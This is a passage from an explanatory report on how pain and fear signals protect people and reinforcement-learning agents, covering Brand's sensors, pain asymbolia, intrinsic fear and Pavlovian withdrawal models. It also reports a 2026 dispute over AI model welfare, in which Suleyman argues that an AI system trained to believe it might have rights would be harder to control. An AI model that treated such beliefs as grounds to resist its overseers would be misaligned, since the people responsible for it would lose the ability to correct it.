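Unlike pain, these warnings work only while the patient is wearing the device. *Adherence and the Diabetic Foot* describes one such product, SurroSense Rx, in which custom insoles send their readings to a smartwatch. Someone who walks to the bathroom barefoot at night gets no warning, and neither does someone who has left the watch on a table.

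Obeying an alert can also move the danger elsewhere. *The role of foot pressure measurement*, a review of earlier devices, cites a study in which patients took the load off one risky area, but pressure rose on the outer middle part of the other foot. The review also describes one patient whose open ulcer shrank during two weeks of wearing an audio alarm. Both findings come from short studies, and an alarm that monitors one spot cannot detect changes in the rest of the foot.

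A larger trial is now under way. Vascular News' *WIREDUP trial set to test patient-facing app for diabetic foot ulcer prevention* reports that the trial aims to enrol 400 patients whose ulcers healed within the past year. Everyone gets a diabetic shoe and a custom insole, and one group's insoles also contain pressure and temperature sensors. ClinicalTrialsFinder's *WIREDUP*, a copy of the registry entry, lists 22 April 2026 as the start date and the manufacturer, Orpyx, as the sponsor.

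### Why did the insole do better?

Obeying the insole barely interrupts a patient, who can shift their weight when it buzzes and carry on with the conversation. Charles could obey his device only by leaving the bolt where it was, because the device gave him no safer way to loosen it.

The Manchester patients also had time to learn. The effect on pressure took about 16 weeks to show, whereas Brand's sensors lasted only a week or two and gave false alarms. Even a willing patient would have struggled to learn from such a device which movements were dangerous. Brand's team blamed the failure on the lack of pain, but they never tested a reliable painless alarm over several months.

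The two projects also judged success differently. Brand wanted a signal that would stop a person every time, and one man with a wrench convinced him that he had failed. The Manchester trial measured averages, so some patients may have ignored alerts as Charles did and the group could still have had fewer ulcers. Ulcers usually come from pressure that builds up over many hours, so ignoring one alert does little harm, whereas a person can lose a finger in one careless moment with a sharp tool. If the harm is a catastrophe in the sense used in this report, Brand's standard is the right one, and the success of the insoles is little evidence about whether a painless warning would meet it.

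A lack of motivation seems a weaker explanation. Brand's patients were volunteers, and most people with leprosy have felt pain earlier in life, so they knew what the shock was meant to stand for.

One of Brand's patients suggests that a very small area of real pain sensation can protect a whole hand. Pedro had lost all feeling in his left hand except for a spot on the palm about the size of a nickel. He approached objects with that spot first, and used it to test the temperature of a coffee cup before picking it up. He had kept the hand free of damage for fifteen years. Pedro is only one case, and he may have been unusually careful, but Brand's best glove, which had twenty sensors, did not achieve this. Pedro's spot was part of the hand it protected, it was always working, and he had organised his habits around it.

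### Pain that people don't mind

Brand's failure raises the question of what pain adds to the detection of damage. Part of the answer comes from patients in whom the sensation of pain has become separated from the urge to escape it.

In pain asymbolia, a rare result of brain damage, people say they feel pain but do not seem bothered by it. The neurologist Marcelo Berthier and colleagues described six such patients in 1988, all with damage to the insula, a region deep inside the cortex. The patients showed little or no emotional reaction to painful stimuli anywhere on the body. The philosopher Nikola Grahek argued from such cases that the feeling of pain is separate from its unpleasantness, and that pain without the unpleasantness no longer moves people to act.

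Drugs can produce something similar. The essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett on patients given morphine after a pain has started. They commonly report that the pain is as intense as ever but they no longer mind it. Lobotomy patients describe their pain in much the same way.

The essay also describes the opposite case, a man whose stroke had damaged the part of his brain that handles touch. He could no longer feel heat normally on one side of his body. When researchers heated a spot on his arm enough, he became agitated and described a "clearly unpleasant" feeling in the arm, but he would not call it pain or burning and could not say exactly where it was.

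| Case | What the person notices | Is it unpleasant? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary burn | Pain at the burned spot | Yes |
| Tanya, a girl with CIP whom Brand treated, bites her finger | Tingling | No |
| Morphine given after pain has started | Pain as intense as before | Patients no longer mind it |
| Heat on the stroke patient's arm | A vague feeling somewhere in the arm | Yes |
| Brand's volunteer grips too hard | A shock in the armpit | Yes |

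Tanya's case shows that detection gives little protection without the urge to escape. She rather enjoyed the tingling, and learned that she could get her way by pretending to bite. By the age of eleven, she had lost both legs and most of her fingers.

The stroke patient and Brand's volunteers had the opposite difficulty, since both felt something bad that did not clearly indicate its cause. Similarly, a reinforcement learning agent that receives only a single number as a penalty must work out from many trials which of its actions caused it.

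The philosopher Colin Klein disputes Grahek's reading of asymbolia. He argues that these patients have lost a general capacity to care about their own bodies, and that their pain may be normal. Berthier's patients lend this some support, because they also failed to react to threatening gestures, which cause no pain. A designer who wants a robot to protect itself must, on Grahek's account, add unpleasantness or something with the same function to the damage signal. If Klein is right, the signal may need no change, and the robot needs a lasting concern for its body that makes such signals matter. Brand made a similar point when he complained that his shocks had no link to the patient's sense of self.

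### Does a penalty have to be felt?

A penalty compels a learning agent in a way that Brand's alarms never compelled Charles. When a robot receives a penalty of −1 for a fall, its training algorithm lowers the estimated value of the actions that led to the fall, and the robot then chooses them less often. The robot doesn't decide whether the penalty matters. It usually can't turn the penalty off either, because software outside its control computes it. On this functional view, the penalty works because of where it enters the calculation, and the calculation doesn't require any feeling.

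Even the sign of a reward is partly a matter of convention. The essay quotes an argument by Brian Tomasik, who writes about the moral status of simple artificial agents. If an agent acts for a fixed number of steps *T*, adding the same constant *c* to every reward (*r*′ₜ = *r*ₜ + *c*) raises the total for every possible course of action by *Tc*, so the best one stays the best. Suppose a robot walks for 100 steps and loses 1 point per fall. A careful gait with one fall scores −1 and a hasty gait with three falls scores −3. If the designer adds 2 points per step, the scores become 199 and 197. Every reward is now positive, but the careful gait still scores higher.

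The argument depends on the number of steps being fixed. If a fall ends the walk, a bonus of 2 points per step gives the robot a new reason to stay upright, and a penalty of 2 points per step would teach it to fall over immediately. But when the number of steps is fixed, a robot that called for help when damaged would still do so after the designer added a constant to every reward, so it is hard to believe that the constant could turn suffering into pleasure.

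Tomasik distinguishes negative from positive experiences by the agent's behavior. The agent tries to leave a negative experience and to avoid it in future. This criterion fits injury well, because an agent that enjoyed being repaired would have a reason to hurt itself. It is harder to apply to a machine that balances a pole, because we could equally well describe the machine as seeking balance or as avoiding a fall.

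*Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* goes further and claims that the felt quality of pain is its motivating force. The essay asks why evolution did not give us minds that enjoy whatever their plans require, so that running over hot sand towards water would feel good. It answers that plans can be wrong. If the sand is hotter than expected or the water isn't there, such a mind has nothing to correct it, whereas pain still signals the state of the body, regardless of the plan. This is a good explanation of why an agent needs a cost signal that its planning cannot override, but it doesn't show that the signal must be felt. The claim that pain without motivation is not pain is also hard to reconcile with the morphine patients in the same essay, who insist that they are still in pain.

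An artificial signal can protect a learning agent as pain protects an animal, but that alone gives us no reason to think the signal hurts. Describing the signal as arithmetic doesn't prove that it is painless either, since we could also describe nerve cells firing without mentioning pain. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger argues that this uncertainty calls for caution, because software that suffers could be copied in enormous numbers. He has proposed a moratorium until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it.

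Two AI companies disagreed in public about a milder form of caution in 2026. In January, Anthropic published a document setting out the values and behaviour it wants its AI model Claude to have. In it, Anthropic says it is not sure whether Claude is a "moral patient", a being whose interests matter in their own right, but considers the possibility plausible enough to justify care. From November, Anthropic also banned extreme and repeated cruelty to its models with no discernible purpose, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* (2026). It had earlier described its approach as a search for low-cost measures and said it was not claiming that its models were sentient, as ETCentric's *New Anthropic Safety Updates Focus on Claude's Well-Being* reported.

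Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, thinks even this is a mistake. In *A warning about ‘model welfare’*, Suleyman (2026) states flatly that AI systems do not feel or suffer, and argues that a system trained to believe it might have rights would be much harder to control. He also points out that Anthropic trains Claude on the document, so when Claude expresses uncertainty about its own moral status, it is repeating what it was taught. That objection is sound, though it applies equally to a model trained to deny having feelings. His confidence that there is nothing to protect is less well supported, because he thinks consciousness is very likely biological but grants that the science is not settled.

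One of Suleyman's reasons is that language models have no drive to survive or to keep a body stable, which he regards as the kind of basis that feeling arises from. This is less reassuring for a robot with an internal aversive signal, because its designer has deliberately given it something like a drive to stay intact. Suleyman could reply that the robot still isn't alive. A designer who doesn't want to rely on that reply has a reason to prefer a stair gate or a shield where one is enough, since either can stop the robot at the top step without an aversive signal.

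## How do learned fear signals make exploration safer?

A pain signal arrives with the injury, so it can only help prevent later ones. If a robot on a landing loses a point only when it hits the bottom of the stairs, the penalty may prevent the next fall but comes too late to stop this one. Fear acts earlier, because an animal learns which sights and places came before an injury and backs away when it meets them again. Engineers have given learning agents a similar signal in two main ways. In intrinsic fear, a second network learns to predict catastrophe. The other method learns how much punishment to expect in each place and uses that estimate to push the agent towards withdrawing.

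### Why agents forget their falls

Ordinary value learning already carries a penalty backwards in time, so it isn't obvious why an agent needs fear as well. In Q-learning, the agent keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the return from taking action *a* in state *s* and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step it moves that estimate towards a target,

*y* = *r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′),

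where *r* is the reward it has just received, *s*′ is the new state, and the maximum is over the actions *a*′ available there. A fall lowers the estimate for the stride that caused it, and later updates pass the loss back to any earlier stride that left no way out.

If the agent stores its estimates in a table with one entry for each state and action, updating one entry leaves the others unchanged. A deep Q-network (DQN) replaces the table with a neural network and usually trains it on a buffer of recent experience. Lipton and colleagues point out that once the robot stops falling, its old falls drop out of the buffer and the network trains only on safe walking. In what is called catastrophic forgetting, each update can shift the estimates for states the robot no longer visits, until the top step has a high estimated value again. A larger penalty doesn't fix this, because the penalty leaves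 the buffer along with the fall.

The toy problem Adventure Seeker illustrates the effect. A player stands on a hill that rises to the right, at a position between 0 and 1. Each turn, the player moves 0.01 to the left or right, plus some random noise, and earns a reward equal to the position. The player falls off if they go past either end. The solution is simply to move right until the edge is near, then move left. A DQN finds a good policy quickly, but with further training it comes to always move right, and the player falls.

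### How intrinsic fear works

The second network, the fear model *F*, scores each state from 0 to 1 for the danger of an imminent catastrophe. It learns from the agent's own history. When an episode ends in catastrophe, the agent copies the last few states into a danger buffer and the earlier ones into a safe buffer. The fear radius is the number of states that count as dangerous. With a radius of 5, the last five states before a fall count as dangerous and the rest of that walk counts as safe.

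After every step, the agent trains *F* on a batch in which half the states come from the danger buffer, labelled 1, and half from the safe buffer, labelled 0. Catastrophes are rare enough for the agent to keep every dangerous state, so *F* continues to train on a fall from the first day even if the robot has not fallen for a million steps.

The score then enters the target for the ordinary Q-network:

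*y* = *r* + max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − λ*F*(*s*′).

Lipton and colleagues leave out γ here. The fear factor λ sets the weight given to fear, and they raise it gradually from zero to make training steadier. Suppose λ is 40, and a stride towards the stairs earns 1, leads to a state worth 20 and has a fear score of 0.6. Its target is 1 + 20 − 24 = −3. A stride away from the stairs that earns 0.5, leads to a state worth 19 and has a fear score of zero has a target of 19.5, so the robot learns to turn back several strides before the edge.

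Training *F* on half-and-half batches makes its scores higher than the true risk. Suppose one spot on the landing makes up 1% of the danger buffer and 1% of the safe buffer. An accurate *F* gives it a score of 0.5. But if the safe buffer is a thousand times larger, the robot has passed that spot safely about a thousand times for every time it went on to fall. The inflated scores make the agent cautious around anything it has seen before a catastrophe, whether or not it was the cause.

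### What the fear can cost

Fear changes what the agent optimises, so it could make the agent worse at its task. Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on that loss. They assume that every reward lies between 0 and 1, that the fear model is accurate, and that the best policy for the original task spends at most a fraction ε of its time in danger states. (This ε is unrelated to ε-greedy exploration.) Under these assumptions, the best policy with fear included earns at most λε less average reward per step than the best policy for the original task.

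The proof starts with the best policy for the original task and adds the fear penalty. This policy is in danger at most a fraction ε of the time, and each penalty is at most λ, so its average reward drops by no more than λε. The best policy under the fear penalty must do at least as well when both are penalized, and removing the penalty can only raise its reward. Its average reward on the original task is therefore at most λε below the best possible.

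With λ = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, the loss is at most 0.005 per step. Lipton and colleagues used λ = 40 on the hill. With the same ε, that raises the limit to 0.4 per step, a large share of a reward that can't exceed 1.

The theorem bounds lost reward but not the number of catastrophes. The bound is also loose when an agent must work close to danger to perform well. Lipton and colleagues imagine a robot barber that receives more reward for a closer shave. The best barber's blade is within a few movements of a cut nearly all the time, so ε is close to 1 and the bound on lost reward is almost λ per step.

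A second theorem allows for mistakes in the fear model. The loss from these mistakes shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of training examples. Those examples are easy to collect in a video game, but a real robot has to fall to produce the dangerous half of them.

### From the hill to Atari

In the hill task, every agent with intrinsic fear permanently stopped falling within 14 runs, while the plain DQN kept falling. However, the method cannot prevent an agent's first fall.

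The fear radius strongly affected results in Cart-Pole, where the agent pushes a cart left and right to keep a pole upright. With a short radius, some agents survived for millions of steps while others kept dropping the pole. In the bad runs, the fear score was above zero only for the last five moves before a fall, when it was too late to save the pole. In the good runs, the score was often between 0.1 and 0.5, which probably warned the agent while it could still recover. Lipton and colleagues settled on a radius of 20. A designer has to know roughly how long a recovery takes before choosing the radius.

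Lipton and colleagues also tested three Atari games, counting each lost life as a catastrophe, with a radius of 5 and a fear factor of 0.5. In Asteroids, the fearful agent scored more and died less. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, a plain DQN exploring at random never scored within the time allowed, but the fearful agent learned to cross. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the fearful agent scored more but lost lives at about the same rate. They suggest that it may have learned to trade lives for points.

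They also tested a simpler remedy, replaying the catastrophes more often when training the ordinary network, but it did no better than the plain DQN. The agent apparently needed the warning about the states that came before a catastrophe.

### Learning fear from others

In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) tried to make an agent fear a danger without having to experience it, as children can fear traffic without walking into it. Their agent has to reach a goal along a pavement. Stepping into the street ends the episode without any penalty, so the agent gets no direct signal that anything went wrong. They recorded 38 three-action approaches to the street and 38 harmless movements. A network with a memory compares the agent's latest three views with these examples. If the resemblance to an approach passes a threshold, the agent loses reward.

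Without fear, the agent lasted an average of 115 out of 150 possible steps. The average rose to 129 with a fear threshold of 0.25, at which even a loose resemblance is punished, and to 135 with a threshold of 0.60. With a threshold of 0.95 it was 108, slightly worse than with no fear. An earlier version that reacted to a single view instead of a sequence lasted only 61 steps. Its fear signal was nearly always slightly active, so the agent kept losing a little reward, and ending the episode early became its best option.

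The agents stayed out of the street for longer, but this is a modest achievement because they rarely reached the goal at any setting. Their average reward was about 0.001 at best, compared with 0.77 for earlier methods that start from a known good policy. Still, Sanchez and colleagues showed that an agent can learn some fear from a few dozen examples without experiencing the danger itself.

### Fear that calls for help

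In *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) use a fear score to decide when a car should stop driving itself. Several networks use the current situation and the planned action to predict what happens next and how likely a safety violation is. The fear score is a weighted average of the predicted risk and the networks' uncertainty, so an unfamiliar junction can raise it even if the networks predict no crash.

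When the score passes a threshold, an expert takes control of the car. The expert may be a person, a set of rules or another trained policy. The threshold drops when the networks have recently predicted badly, so the expert takes over more readily in unfamiliar surroundings. The agent later imitates the expert's actions, giving more weight to those that seem better than its own. Fear also lowers the agent's value estimates, much as in intrinsic fear. The design combines internal and external safeguards because the agent's own estimate of danger triggers an outside override.

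The main test used 100 traffic scenarios, taken from recorded driving, that the agents had not encountered in training. Each also had an adversarial version in which other cars drove more dangerously, for example by cutting in.

| Agent | Collisions, ordinary traffic | Collisions, adversarial traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Standard learner | 21.2% | 43.8% |
| Earlier fear-based learner, without expert takeover | 12.4% | 29.0% |
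| Hu and colleagues' agent | 8.8% | 13.2% |

The last agent improved on the standard learner while driving only about 0.4 metres per second slower in adversarial traffic. Only the last agent had an expert to learn from, so it is harder to tell how much of the improvement came from fear. A test with a small wheeled robot gives a better comparison. Hu and colleagues' method reached the goal in all 80 trials, compared with 70 for a method that also learns from expert corrections but has no fear signal, and 47 for the standard learner. Expert teaching seems to account for much of the improvement, and fear may have added to it by prompting requests for help at the right moments.

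Hu and colleagues warn that the fear score can be wrong when sensors fail or a situation is highly unusual, and they do not claim that the method guarantees safety. A real car would also need an expert ready to take over within moments, which costs money and requires attention.

### Keeping reward and punishment apart

Intrinsic fear becomes part of a single value estimate. The second family of methods keeps separate estimates for reward and punishment and combines them only when the agent chooses an action. An early example is MaxPain, from Elfwing and Seymour's *Parallel Reward and Punishment Control in Humans and Robots* (2017). It predicts best-case reward, as in Q-learning, and worst-case punishment, the same division that Seymour describes in the brain.

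At the top step, the robot's best next move is to turn round, so a best-case estimate treats the spot as nearly harmless. That would be right for a robot that never slips and never explores at random. A worst-case estimate assumes the most painful next move. If a fall has a pain of 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, a move onto the top step has an estimated pain of 0.9, the move before it 0.81, and so on back across the landing. This gives the robot a warning that fades with distance, so it can avoid places where one mistake would be serious.

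Elfwing and Seymour report that the design made early exploration safer in a grid world and in a version of mountain car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. Later work applied the design to deep networks and to robot navigation, and *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on this work.

### A fear that fades with surprise

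MaxPain leaves open how strongly the punishment channel should influence the agent's choices. Mahajan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, propose that this should depend on how uncertain the agent is. Their model has an instrumental system, an ordinary Q-learner that counts rewards and punishments together, and a Pavlovian system, which learns only how much punishment to expect in each state. The Pavlovian system pushes the agent towards a fixed set of withdrawal actions without planning, and the push grows with the expected punishment.

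A weight ω between 0 and 1 mixes the instrumental score with the expected punishment. Roughly, each action gets (1 − ω) times its instrumental score, and withdrawal actions also get ω times the expected punishment. Suppose the robot's instrumental score is 0.4 for stepping forward and 0 for stepping back, and the expected punishment is 0.5. With ω at 0.1, forward gets 0.36 and back gets 0.05. With ω at 0.5, forward gets 0.20 and back gets 0.25, so the robot will probably step back. It takes the action with the higher total more often, but not always.

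The model sets ω using a running average of the size of its recent prediction errors, whether outcomes were better or worse than expected. It multiplies this average by a constant κ and caps the result at 1. Psychologists call such a measure Pearce–Hall associability. Fear therefore has more influence on the agent's behavior when its predictions have been poor, and the instrumental system gains control as the world becomes predictable.

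Mahajan and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds. The agent earned 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 0.1 for each visit to a painful square. One move in ten went in an unintended direction. They ran each agent for 1,000 episodes, averaged the results over 10 runs, and measured safety by total pain and efficiency by total steps.

Raising a fixed ω from 0.1 to 0.5 reduced pain but made the agent slower to reach the goal. At 0.9 the agent did badly on both measures. It avoided pain so strongly that it lost track of the goal, and it kept wandering into more pain because an episode ended only at the goal. The agent with a flexible ω was almost as safe as the one fixed at 0.5 and needed far fewer steps. When Mahajan and colleagues moved the goal halfway through another test, the flexible agent found it efficiently, while persistent fear made the fixed agent rigid.

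The flexible ω settled at about 0.42, so fear never went away, because the moves that went astray kept surprising the agent however long it trained. The measure cannot distinguish surprise caused by ignorance from surprise caused by chance, so an agent in a noisy but harmless place may stay frightened. A staircase that hurts the robot in the same way every time eventually stops being surprising, and ω falls, leaving the robot's protection to depend mainly on its ordinary value estimates.

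The simulations also gave the agent a lot of help. Mahajan and colleagues chose κ by searching for values that worked well in each grid world, and they claim only that good settings exist. They found the withdrawal actions by first training an agent in the same world with punishments and no rewards. A reviewer objected that this agent must meet a great deal of danger to learn how to avoid it. They replied that evolution has done this training for animals. A robot's designer would have to train the withdrawal actions in a simulator or write them by hand.

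### The jellyfish experiment

Mahajan and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in people. In virtual reality, 28 healthy volunteers saw jellyfish in four colours and had about two seconds to touch each one or pull their hand back. The wrong choice usually brought a painful electric shock. Touching was always the right response to one colour, and withdrawing was always right for another. For the first half of the experiment, the other two colours gave a shock half the time whatever the person did. After that, one became safer to touch and the other safer to avoid.

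Fear should make people pull back even from jellyfish they ought to touch. If ω rises and falls with uncertainty, this tendency should weaken as the task becomes more predictable.

Volunteers received an average of 88.96 shocks in 240 trials. Guessing would have led to about 120, and a player who knew every right answer from the start would have received about 66. The volunteers learned a fair amount, but direct tests of their behaviour did not confirm the theory. The tendency to withdraw fell just short of significance in their choices (*p* = 0.0504) and was not significant in their reaction times (*p* = 0.088). The predicted decline of that tendency was not significant either, with *p* = 0.76 for choices and 0.15 for reaction times. The only clear result was a general tendency to touch the jellyfish. Mahajan and colleagues attribute the lack of confirmation to noisy measures, which do not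 distinguish a fearful withdrawal from a random guess.

The support for flexible fear comes from fitting four models to the data and comparing scores that estimate how well each would predict new choices. Lower scores are better.

| Model | Score, choices only | Score, choices and reaction times |
|---|---|---|
| Simple learning | 8,202 | 12,539 |
| Plus a constant leaning towards one action | 7,960 | 12,303 |
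| Plus a fixed fear | 7,948 | 12,296 |
| Plus a fear that follows uncertainty, instead of a fixed one | 7,864 | 12,206 |

A flexible fear improved the fit noticeably, while a fixed one barely did. This is decent evidence that something like withdrawal changed during the session, but weaker evidence that uncertainty caused the change. Uncertainty only went down, so anything else that faded over the 240 trials, such as the sting of the shocks as people got used to them, could produce a similar result. Making some jellyfish less predictable in the second half could separate the two explanations, and Mahajan and colleagues acknowledge that this would be a stricter test.

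### When fear stops an agent from learning

An agent that stays away from a place gets no new information about it, so a mistaken fear of that place is never corrected. Mahajan and colleagues show this with a T-shaped maze that has a small reward on the left and a larger one on the right, behind a patch of painful squares. The right is marginally better even after counting the pain, and an agent without fear visits both ends about equally often. At higher fixed values of ω, the agent went right less often, and the value of the larger reward no longer spread back to the squares that lead to it. In another maze, with three routes, fear reduced pain up to an ω of about 0.7. Higher values could increase both the pain and the number of steps.

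Intrinsic fear could have the same problem. The states before a robot's fall may include a harmless patch of carpet. If the robot then avoids the carpet, it never collects the safe examples that would lower its score.

Mahajan and colleagues connect this to anxiety and chronic pain. In their model of chronic pain, the agent starts in a painful place and can move to a goal or stay still. An agent with a constant, strong fear of moving often stays there, in pain, while the flexible agent gets out. The model follows an established account of chronic pain, in which people avoid moving because they expect it to hurt and so never find out that moving would help. Seymour adds that inactivity can itself damage tissue, which gives the person further reason to be afraid.

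Mahajan and colleagues suggest that some anxious people may have a normal amount of fear, rather than too much as many theories hold, but fail to turn it down once a situation becomes predictable. If so, treatment should help people work out which threats they can control, instead of trying to reduce fear across the board. The review *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning* also treats this failure as a possible explanation for certain clinical symptoms. So far the idea rests on simulations, and the jellyfish study included only healthy people. Sanchez and colleagues likewise compare their most easily frightened agents to people with generalised anxiety disorder based on a resemblance in behaviour.

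Engineers have tried to prevent over-avoidance by adding a bonus for unexpected penalties. In *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a robot loses reward for hard impacts but regains some when it mispredicts the size of the penalty. This encourages the robot to touch things and learn how hard is too hard. The bonus shrinks for violent impacts, because otherwise the robot could gain reward by hitting things in new ways. A larger bonus makes the task easier to learn but also makes the robot rougher on average.

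Hu and colleagues use surprise in the opposite way, to make the car request help sooner. Both choices are sensible, since a robot finger can safely learn about cups by bumping into them, but a car can't learn about pedestrians that way. Seymour argues that the brain faces a similar trade-off between learning and avoiding harm, and that it manages this partly by adjusting pain itself. A brief pain should hurt more when the person can still learn from it and act on what they learn.

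### Can a large enough reward outweigh fear?

A reviewer of Mahajan and colleagues' paper objected that a weighted fear signal is not strictly safe, because the agent will accept death if the promised reward is large enough. With ω at 0.5, the robot in the earlier example preferred stepping back, which scored 0.25, to stepping forward, which scored 0.20. If something valuable at the bottom of the stairs raises the instrumental score for stepping forward from 0.4 to 2, its weighted score rises to 1.00 and the robot steps forward. The flexible version is no stricter, since ω can fall further as the agent gets used to its surroundings. The reviewer suggested discarding any plan whose expected harm exceeds a fixed threshold, however large the reward.

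Intrinsic fear has the same limitation, since λ sets a finite penalty that an agent may accept in exchange for enough reward, as the submarine in Seaquest may have done. A designer can sometimes make the penalty large enough to prevent this. Hu and colleagues choose their penalty for a crash so that a path that ends in one always scores below a path that doesn't. They assume that rewards are bounded and that a crash follows within a fixed number of steps once the car is on a dangerous course. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the discount factor is 0.99 and the crash comes within ten steps, a penalty above about 10.6 is enough, ignoring the fear term. But this only settles the choice between a certain crash and a safe route. An agent that maximises its average return may still accept a 1% chance of a crash on a route with high rewards.

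The same reviewer doubted that the model needs a separate fear system, since an ordinary Q-learner might behave just as cautiously if the designer made every punishment larger. Mahajan and colleagues had not tested this. They conceded the point and say they do not argue that a separate system is necessary. They present it as one way a brain could be sensitive to punishment, and see an advantage in how much neuroscientists already know about the circuits involved in fear. The missing comparison would be easy to run by multiplying the punishments for a single Q-learner by two, five and ten, and checking whether any version matches the flexible agent on both pain and steps.

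Mahajan and colleagues also argue that a separate system keeps a memory of punishment that larger rewards cannot erase. This matters less in their grid worlds, because the agents store their values in tables, which don't suffer from catastrophic forgetting. A separate record could be more useful for an agent built on a neural network. The danger buffer in intrinsic fear is such a record, and it lets the agent keep learning from falls long after its ordinary training data no longer include them.

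## What must an agent remember about damage it has felt?

The danger buffer in intrinsic fear stores the moments before a catastrophe, so it stays empty if damage builds up without one. A robot that climbs stairs every day without falling still wears out its knees a little with each step. People with CIP can ruin their joints just as gradually. *Nociception as a Control Primitive* (Maass, 2026) uses proofs and simulations to study how an agent can slow this kind of damage when it has only one body to learn with.

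### Why a body learns its wear rate only by wearing

In the model, every period of work uses up some of the body's integrity, *M*:

*M*ₜ₊₁ = *M*ₜ − *d*/κ,

where *d* is the strain of the work and κ is the body's wear resistance. Bodies differ in κ, and no agent can observe its own.

Suppose a year of kneeling removes 1% of the cartilage from a tough knee and 2% from a weak one. The difference grows by one percentage point a year, so a test accurate only to five points can't detect it for five years. By then the weak knee has lost a tenth of its cartilage. If gentler work halves the rate of loss, the difference takes ten years to detect, and the weak knee has still lost a tenth by then.

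An agent trained on thousands of simulated bodies before deployment learns how fast a typical body wears, but not how fast its own body will wear. Maass therefore fixes the policy at the start of the agent's life and lets the agent carry forward only a record of what it has felt.

The agent feels a signal that rises with the strain of the current activity and with the wear so far. The signal is present only during the work that causes it, so it indicates its cause more clearly than a shock in the armpit did for Brand's volunteers. The agent can infer little about κ from it, because the simulated bodies differ in sensitivity and their readings are noisy, as people's pain thresholds are. A strong signal could come from a weak knee or just from sensitive nerves. Everything the agent could observe explained at most 4% of the variation in wear resistance. Without the noise and the differences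 in sensitivity, the signal alone would have explained 63% to 75%, so a robot with accurate, calibrated sensors might be able to estimate its wear rate.

### Why untried work looks free

Each year, the agent picks the mix of activities with the highest expected output, provided the expected strain stays below a ceiling. The ceiling comes from laboratory measurements of the stress at which cartilage starts to fail. The agent learns the strain of an activity only by doing it, and assumes that untried activities cause none.

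A simpler version has one activity per year and invented strains. Laying tiles produces 100 units a year with a strain of 0.9. Fitting carpet produces 90 with a strain of 0.7. Spreading screed, the layer of mortar under a floor, produces 75 with a strain of 0.3. The ceiling on strain is 0.5.

In the first year all three activities look harmless, so the agent lays tiles and feels damage of 0.9, which rules tiles out. In the second year it switches to carpet, the most productive activity it hasn't tried, although screed would do far less damage. It feels damage of 0.7, which rules out carpet too.

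What the agent does in its third year depends on what it remembers. If it remembers both previous years, it moves to screed and stays there. If it remembers only the last year, tiles seem harmless again, and it alternates between tiles and carpet without ever trying screed. If it remembers nothing, every activity always seems harmless, so it lays tiles every year and the signal makes no difference. The table assumes that a knee can take 9 units of strain in total and that everyone retires after 25 years.

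| What the agent remembers | First four years | Years worked | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Tiles, tiles, tiles, tiles | 10 | 1,000 |
| Last year only | Tiles, carpet, tiles, carpet | 11 | 1,050 |
| Everything it has felt | Tiles, carpet, screed, screed | 25 | 1,915 |

Many exploration methods assume that untried actions are good, so that the agent will try them. This helps the agent find rewards, but here it sends the agent to the job with the next-highest expected reward instead of the least damaging one.

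### Two thousand simulated floor layers

Maass simulated the knees of 2,000 floor layers who start work at 16 and retire by 65. The workers divide their time among eight kinds of work, and as their cartilage wears, they lose the ability to bend their knees far enough to kneel. Workers whose output over three years falls below half the healthy level lose the job. The simulation runs each worker through several careers, with and without the signal and the memory, so every comparison is between two versions of the same worker.

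Workers who felt nothing lasted until age 55.2 on average and produced 33.7 in the model's units. Those who felt the strain and remembered all of it lasted until 59.6 and produced 36.1. Workers who remembered only the previous year lasted until 56.2 at best, so feeling alone added about one of the 4.4 extra years, and memory added the rest. These forgetful workers returned to heavy work six to seven times in a career, while those with a full memory never did. Near the end of their careers, the forgetful workers still spent 70% of their time on their knees, the same as workers who felt nothing, compared with 44% for those with a full memory.

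About three workers in ten would have reached 65 anyway, and the others' careers lengthened by 6.3 years on average. Nobody's career got shorter, but 23% of workers produced less over their lifetime. For example, a worker with tough knees may give up productive kneeling work that their knees could have tolerated.

These results all come from one author's simulations, and the numbers depend on choices that nobody has checked against real workers. The spread of wear resistance is not based on any study, and varying it moved the gain between 3.1 and 5.6 years. In a milder version, where a worn knee loses 8 degrees of bend instead of 18, the signal and memory added only 1.5 years and reduced output. Maass also warns that fixing errors in the simulations tended to enlarge the effect, which would happen if an author looked harder for errors when results were disappointing. Maass compared three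 levels of severity with disability pension records for Swedish construction workers, and only the 18-degree version came reasonably close on both how many workers left early and how young they were.

### When advance knowledge does better

Workers who spared their knees from the first day worked until age 61.5, almost two years longer than those who relied on feeling and memory. They produced less, 34.4 against 36.1, because they passed up more productive work that their knees could have tolerated. In the three-activity example, an agent that spreads screed from the start misses two years of such work. It works for the same 25 years but produces 1,875 instead of 1,915.

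A more flexible rule does even better. It gives the worker a fixed estimate of how much strain each kind of work causes, in place of any feeling. With deliberately high estimates, workers lasted until 61.6 and produced 35.3. With more moderate estimates, they produced 37.0 and lasted as long as the feeling worker. A good rule given in advance can therefore beat feeling on output as well as on lifespan.

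Maass does not accept these rules as a baseline because they depend on knowing which work is gentlest, and a newcomer to the trade doesn't know that. This is reasonable if the question is what an isolated individual needs. But apprentices learn from older colleagues, and an engineer usually knows which movements load a joint most. For most robots, the rule is therefore the natural starting point, and the signal is worth adding only if it improves on the rule.

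It did poorly on that test. Agents that had practised on roughly 20,000 simulated careers gained 0.65 years from the signal and memory, and their output fell by 0.54. Maass had predicted a gain of at least two years and no loss of output. Removing only the memory did not make these agents measurably more likely to lose the job.

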